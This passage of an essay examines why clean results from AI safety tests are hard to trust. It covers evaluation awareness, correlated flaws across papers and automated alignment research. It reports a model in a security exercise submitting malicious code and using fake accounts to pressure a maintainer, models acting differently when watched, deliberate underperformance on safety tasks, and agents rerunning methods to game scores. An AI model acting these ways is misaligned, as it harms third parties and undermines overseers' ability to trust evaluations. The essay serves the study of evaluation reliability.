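The four known incidents served as a small positive control. Detecting all four is compatible with a detection rate as low as 47%. All four also came from tests built by the same outside partner, so an unfamiliar kind of incident may be harder to find.

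### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes a much broader claim of the same kind. One of its main conclusions is that Anthropic's models are very unlikely to have severe and pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. (A misaligned model pursues aims its developers did not intend.) The company bases this conclusion partly on experience with earlier models and partly on its alignment tests.

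In October, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this part of the document in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was indeed low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and less on the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the document "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

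That last doubt is about the missing positive control. Without one, nobody can tell how far to trust a reassuring answer. A model's limited capabilities are a separate reason for reassurance, but a temporary one, because someone has to check them again for every stronger model.

The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the document, and the company could have vetoed publication or removed passages, though it removed nothing. Even so, they saw examples that the public version left out, which made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An outside reader would therefore have given the null result too much weight.

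A claim that a model has not yet crossed a danger threshold is also a null result. METR disputed one such claim in November in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on much more non-public data. METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating AI research.

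### When a model suspects a test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests new models before release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes a test in which a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered, in 96% of cases, that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

A safety test is useful only if the model behaves in it as it would in ordinary use. A dangerous model that recognizes the test may behave well for that reason, and its result then looks the same as a safe model's. This raises e in the Bayes factor, the chance of a clean result from a dangerous model.

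Suppose a model completes 300 test cases without misbehaving. By the rule of three, the tester can say with 95% confidence that it misbehaves in less than about 1% of such cases. But if the model believed only 4% of the cases were real, and behaved well in the others because it suspected a test, then only 12 cases are evidence of how it behaves in real use, and they are compatible with a misbehavior rate of up to 22%. To bring that limit back down to 1%, the tester would need 7,500 cases, and would also have to assume that the few convincing ones resemble real use.

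Null results are hardest to verify when a model may suspect it is being tested, since it can suspect a test and still behave as it would have otherwise. Nobody seems to know how often this happens. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, readings of the model's internal activity connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made. The figure for the earlier Opus 5.5 was 36%. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much this awareness changed the model's behavior, or in which direction. A laboratory could measure the effect by running the same cases with more and fewer signs of a test, but a finding of "no difference" would also be a null result that needs verifying.

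A low rate of suspicion would need checking too, because models can increasingly reason without writing their reasoning down. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* that AISI found GPT-6 Astra could solve, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The previous best was about 6 minutes. AISI also found that models sometimes behave differently depending on whether someone is monitoring them.

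Suspicion weakens a finding that a model misbehaved much less than it weakens a null result. In July 2026, AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a security exercise with internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it.

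Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the situation in simulated copies. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating bad behavior as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

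So a tester should give misbehavior almost full weight and good behavior less, which makes improvement hard to establish. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but that AISI and Anthropic disagree about why. The newer models could be better trained, or they could be recognizing the test.

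### Misleading assessments from well-meaning agents

So far, people have designed the tests. If agents take over more of the work, they might also underperform on purpose. *Benevolent Schemers and Where to Find Them* (N8 Programs, 2026) cites an OpenAI report of a model doing so on safety research tasks.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, set sabotage aside. They argue that agents with no hidden aims could still produce a convincing and badly wrong safety assessment, by which they mean an estimate of the probability that the next model is not secretly pursuing goals of its own. The argument goes roughly as follows:

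1. Nobody can measure a powerful model's alignment directly, because that would mean putting it where it could do serious harm and watching. Researchers have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests and experiments on planted models.
2. Someone then has to judge what a result on a substitute implies about the real model. This judgment has no clear criteria, and people get it wrong in systematic ways.
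3. Training on human approval teaches agents to produce research that looks right to people. The errors that survive will tend to be the ones people miss.
4. In most sciences, later work exposes such errors. Here the company may release the model first.

They also expect agents to make mistakes that no person would make, such as saving a test of scheming as "scheming_test.py" where the model under test can read the file name. A reviewer could check the prompts, scoring and statistics without thinking to look at the file name. If the model behaves well because of the name, the result is a false null that nobody intended.

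Bowkis and colleagues' paper contains no experiment, and most of the agent errors it cites are still fairly easy to catch. For example, Kirgis and colleagues' graders spotted the unjustified conclusions in the agents' papers, though the graders already knew the questions well. Bowkis and colleagues worry mostly about later agents, which would produce far more research and might use arguments that people cannot follow.

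### Why ten clean papers can count as little more than three

Bowkis and colleagues also argue that the combined evidence from several papers can mislead even when no single paper contains a mistake. They imagine an agent that writes ten papers, each with some evidence that the next model is not scheming. The ten look very reassuring if treated as independent, but they may all rest on one assumption about how models behave, and if that assumption is wrong, the evidence in all ten fails.

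A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a safe model always passes and a dangerous one passes each paper's test with probability e = 0.5. Suppose also that there is a probability q of a shared flaw that would make every test come out clean whatever the model is like. The Bayes factor of n clean papers in favor of safety is then:

1 / (q + (1 − q)eⁿ)

| Clean papers | No shared flaw | 1% chance of a shared flaw | 10% chance of a shared flaw |
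|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 32 | 24 | 7.8 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 91 | 9.9 |
| 100 | About 10³⁰ | 100 | 10 |

If there is a 10% chance that ten clean papers share a flaw, together they provide slightly more evidence than three independent ones, and ninety more would add almost nothing. This is because the Bayes factor cannot exceed 1/q, where q is the chance of a shared flaw, so the limit here is 10. Someone who started at even odds and treated the ten papers as independent would put the chance of danger at 0.1%, when it is about 9%.

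After ten papers, looking for a shared flaw is therefore much more useful than commissioning an eleventh. Bowkis and colleagues list three possible sources of such a flaw: the agents, which share parameters and training data; the human reviewers, who share biases; and the research process, with its common methods and assumptions. Having another company's model repeat the work addresses only part of what the agents share and does little about the reviewers or the research process. A better check is to run all ten procedures on a model with planted dangerous behavior. If all ten again find nothing, they share a flaw, at least for that kind of behavior.

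Using only a few key papers would simplify the calculation, but Bowkis and colleagues point out that if an agent picks them, people have to trust its judgment of which papers matter. The shared risks can also change from one model to the next. If the next model is the first that can manipulate its own training, every paper that assumed this was impossible becomes unreliable at the same time.

### Carlsmith's case for treating it as normal science

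The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is more hopeful about a large part of this work. In his 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, he separates empirical safety research, which relies on experiments, from conceptual research, which depends more on argument. He thinks people can evaluate empirical research much as they evaluate normal science. Scientists in many fields already know how to inspect methods, repeat experiments and test predictions on new cases, and these skills are also useful for safety experiments.

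Bowkis and colleagues reply with an example from the history of science. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in the aether, the supposed medium for light, and gave it up only after decisive experiments and a better theory. Individual physicists judged poorly, but the field recovered because people kept testing. This process works less well in psychology, where hypotheses are harder to verify. In alignment, they argue, researchers have no safe way to find out that an assessment was too optimistic.

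Carlsmith's comparison with normal science and the reply to it each apply to a different kind of null result. The comparison holds when an agent wrongly reports that a refusal method does not help, because another team can test the method next month and the error only causes some delay. The reply is strongest when an agent wrongly reports that a model is safe, because the next real test may be the release. It is weaker if the company releases the model in stages, starting with a few users under close monitoring, so that it can still correct the error.

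### Successes that a benchmark can check

Anthropic's automated alignment researchers are a good example of what Carlsmith describes. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 look for training methods to reduce ten known faults in small language models, such as deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief) and giving in to jailbreaks.

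Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would propose a method, write a short paper describing it, train the model for about 30 minutes on one processor, and send the result to a separate program for scoring on three to five benchmarks. The agents never saw the test questions. The researchers kept a further benchmark secret from them to see whether the gains carried over.

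For all ten faults, the method at the top of the leaderboard beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark. The methods chosen for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. Chen and colleagues contrast their work with the tasks that worry Bowkis and colleagues, because a benchmark rather than a fallible reviewer decides whether a fix works. A skeptic can load one of the trained models and rerun the held-out test.

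But the study also reports a null result, that the methods largely preserved the models' general abilities. The agents' program rejected a method only if its confidence interval on any of three ability tests fell entirely below the original model's. With 200 or 300 questions per test, a method could lower a score by up to about 11–13 points and still pass. All ten reported methods passed, although scores for following instructions fell for every one of them, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases.

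None of these drops was large enough to fail the check on its own, but together they are hard to attribute to chance. If the methods made no difference, all ten scores would fall in only 1 of 1,024 studies. The ten cases used just five different starting models, so they are not fully independent, but even five drops out of five would happen by chance only once in 32 studies. Chen and colleagues say that the check rules out a collapse in abilities but does not show that abilities are unchanged.

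### What the study reveals about the ideas that failed

The agents tried 1,601 methods, most of which did not finish at the top of a leaderboard. The study provides much weaker evidence about these methods than about the ones that did.

The overall score was a geometric mean, which multiplies the gains on the separate benchmarks and then takes a root. A method that closes 60% of the gap to a perfect score on three benchmarks and gains nothing on the fourth scores zero, the same as a method that does nothing. This is a sensible way to pick a winner, but it hides partial successes. To find them, a checker would have to look at the separate benchmark scores, which the scoring program also returned.

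Each method also had only about 30 minutes of training, so one that learns slowly could look useless. The team counted rerunning the same method in the hope of a better score as cheating, and such reruns made up 26 of the 39 cases of cheating it confirmed. This rule guards against lucky successes, but it probably also means that a good method seldom got a second run after an unlucky first one.

The ideas from people did even worse. Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, covering seven of the ten faults, and ran each with three seeds. On three of the seven faults, no human idea both passed the ability check and scored above zero. But the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a result, whereas the agents' best method was the best of roughly 150. Chen and colleagues warn about both problems and do not call it a direct comparison. Those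 zeros do not show that the ideas cannot work.

The failures are unusually well documented in one respect. Each method has a copy of its code and a paper that the agent had to finish before seeing any result, so someone who wants to retry a failed idea can at least find out exactly what the agent ran.

### Learning from a literature with few failures

The agents did not explore very widely. For sycophancy, 98% of the methods trained the model on better answers it had written itself, following one well-known earlier paper. For power seeking, 95% used a single family of methods. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the dominant literature, which other agents had summarized for the research agents. Removing that summary lowered the gain on sycophancy from 29.4% to 20.7%, though each version was run only once.

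*Dead Science Walking* (2026) is about the problem with relying on a literature that contains so few null results. Suppose 20 teams test a method that does not work, each with a 5% chance of a false positive. On average, one team gets a positive result and publishes it. With the error rates used earlier for a quick experiment, an agent that starts at even odds and reads only that paper should be 91% sure that the method works. If it could also read the 19 failures, and the experiments' faults were independent, the odds would be about 20,000 to 1 against the method working.

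Agents could fill this gap themselves, since they log everything they try. But those logs could contain thousands of failures that nobody has checked. If one agent drops a good idea after a bad run and every later agent reads that the idea failed, nobody may try it again. Agents should therefore label a failure from one short run as inconclusive.

### Whether AI lowers the cost

AI makes some of the checking cheaper. Chen and colleagues estimate that one of their agents cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the processors, compared with the $150 an hour they paid human researchers. An agent can write a second implementation, plant an effect or repeat a run on new seeds while taking up little human time. Some checks would hardly be possible without AI. A person who spent one minute on each of the 9.2 million transcripts that Claude reviewed for Anthropic would need about 75 working years.

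The estimated cost of checking the researcher's result in full covered only compute for training runs, so an agent that worked for free would reduce it only by finding good settings in fewer trials. Chen and colleagues also expect some serious faults to appear only when a model works on a task for days, so observing them reliably would take many long runs.

Agents also produce far more results that might need checking. The 1,601 methods took roughly 800 hours of processor time to train. A search for false nulls would require trying each method at 59 random settings, which would take about 47,000 hours. Someone has to choose which failures are worth retesting, and agents have not been good at this. The agent that rejected six detectors, for example, gave up too soon.

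People have not agreed on how much testing an agent should do before concluding that a model is safe. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but outsiders can hardly tell whether training made the models safer or taught them to do well on the benchmarks. Cotra wants companies to publish the evidence behind their judgments, so that others can work out what a sufficient test would be.
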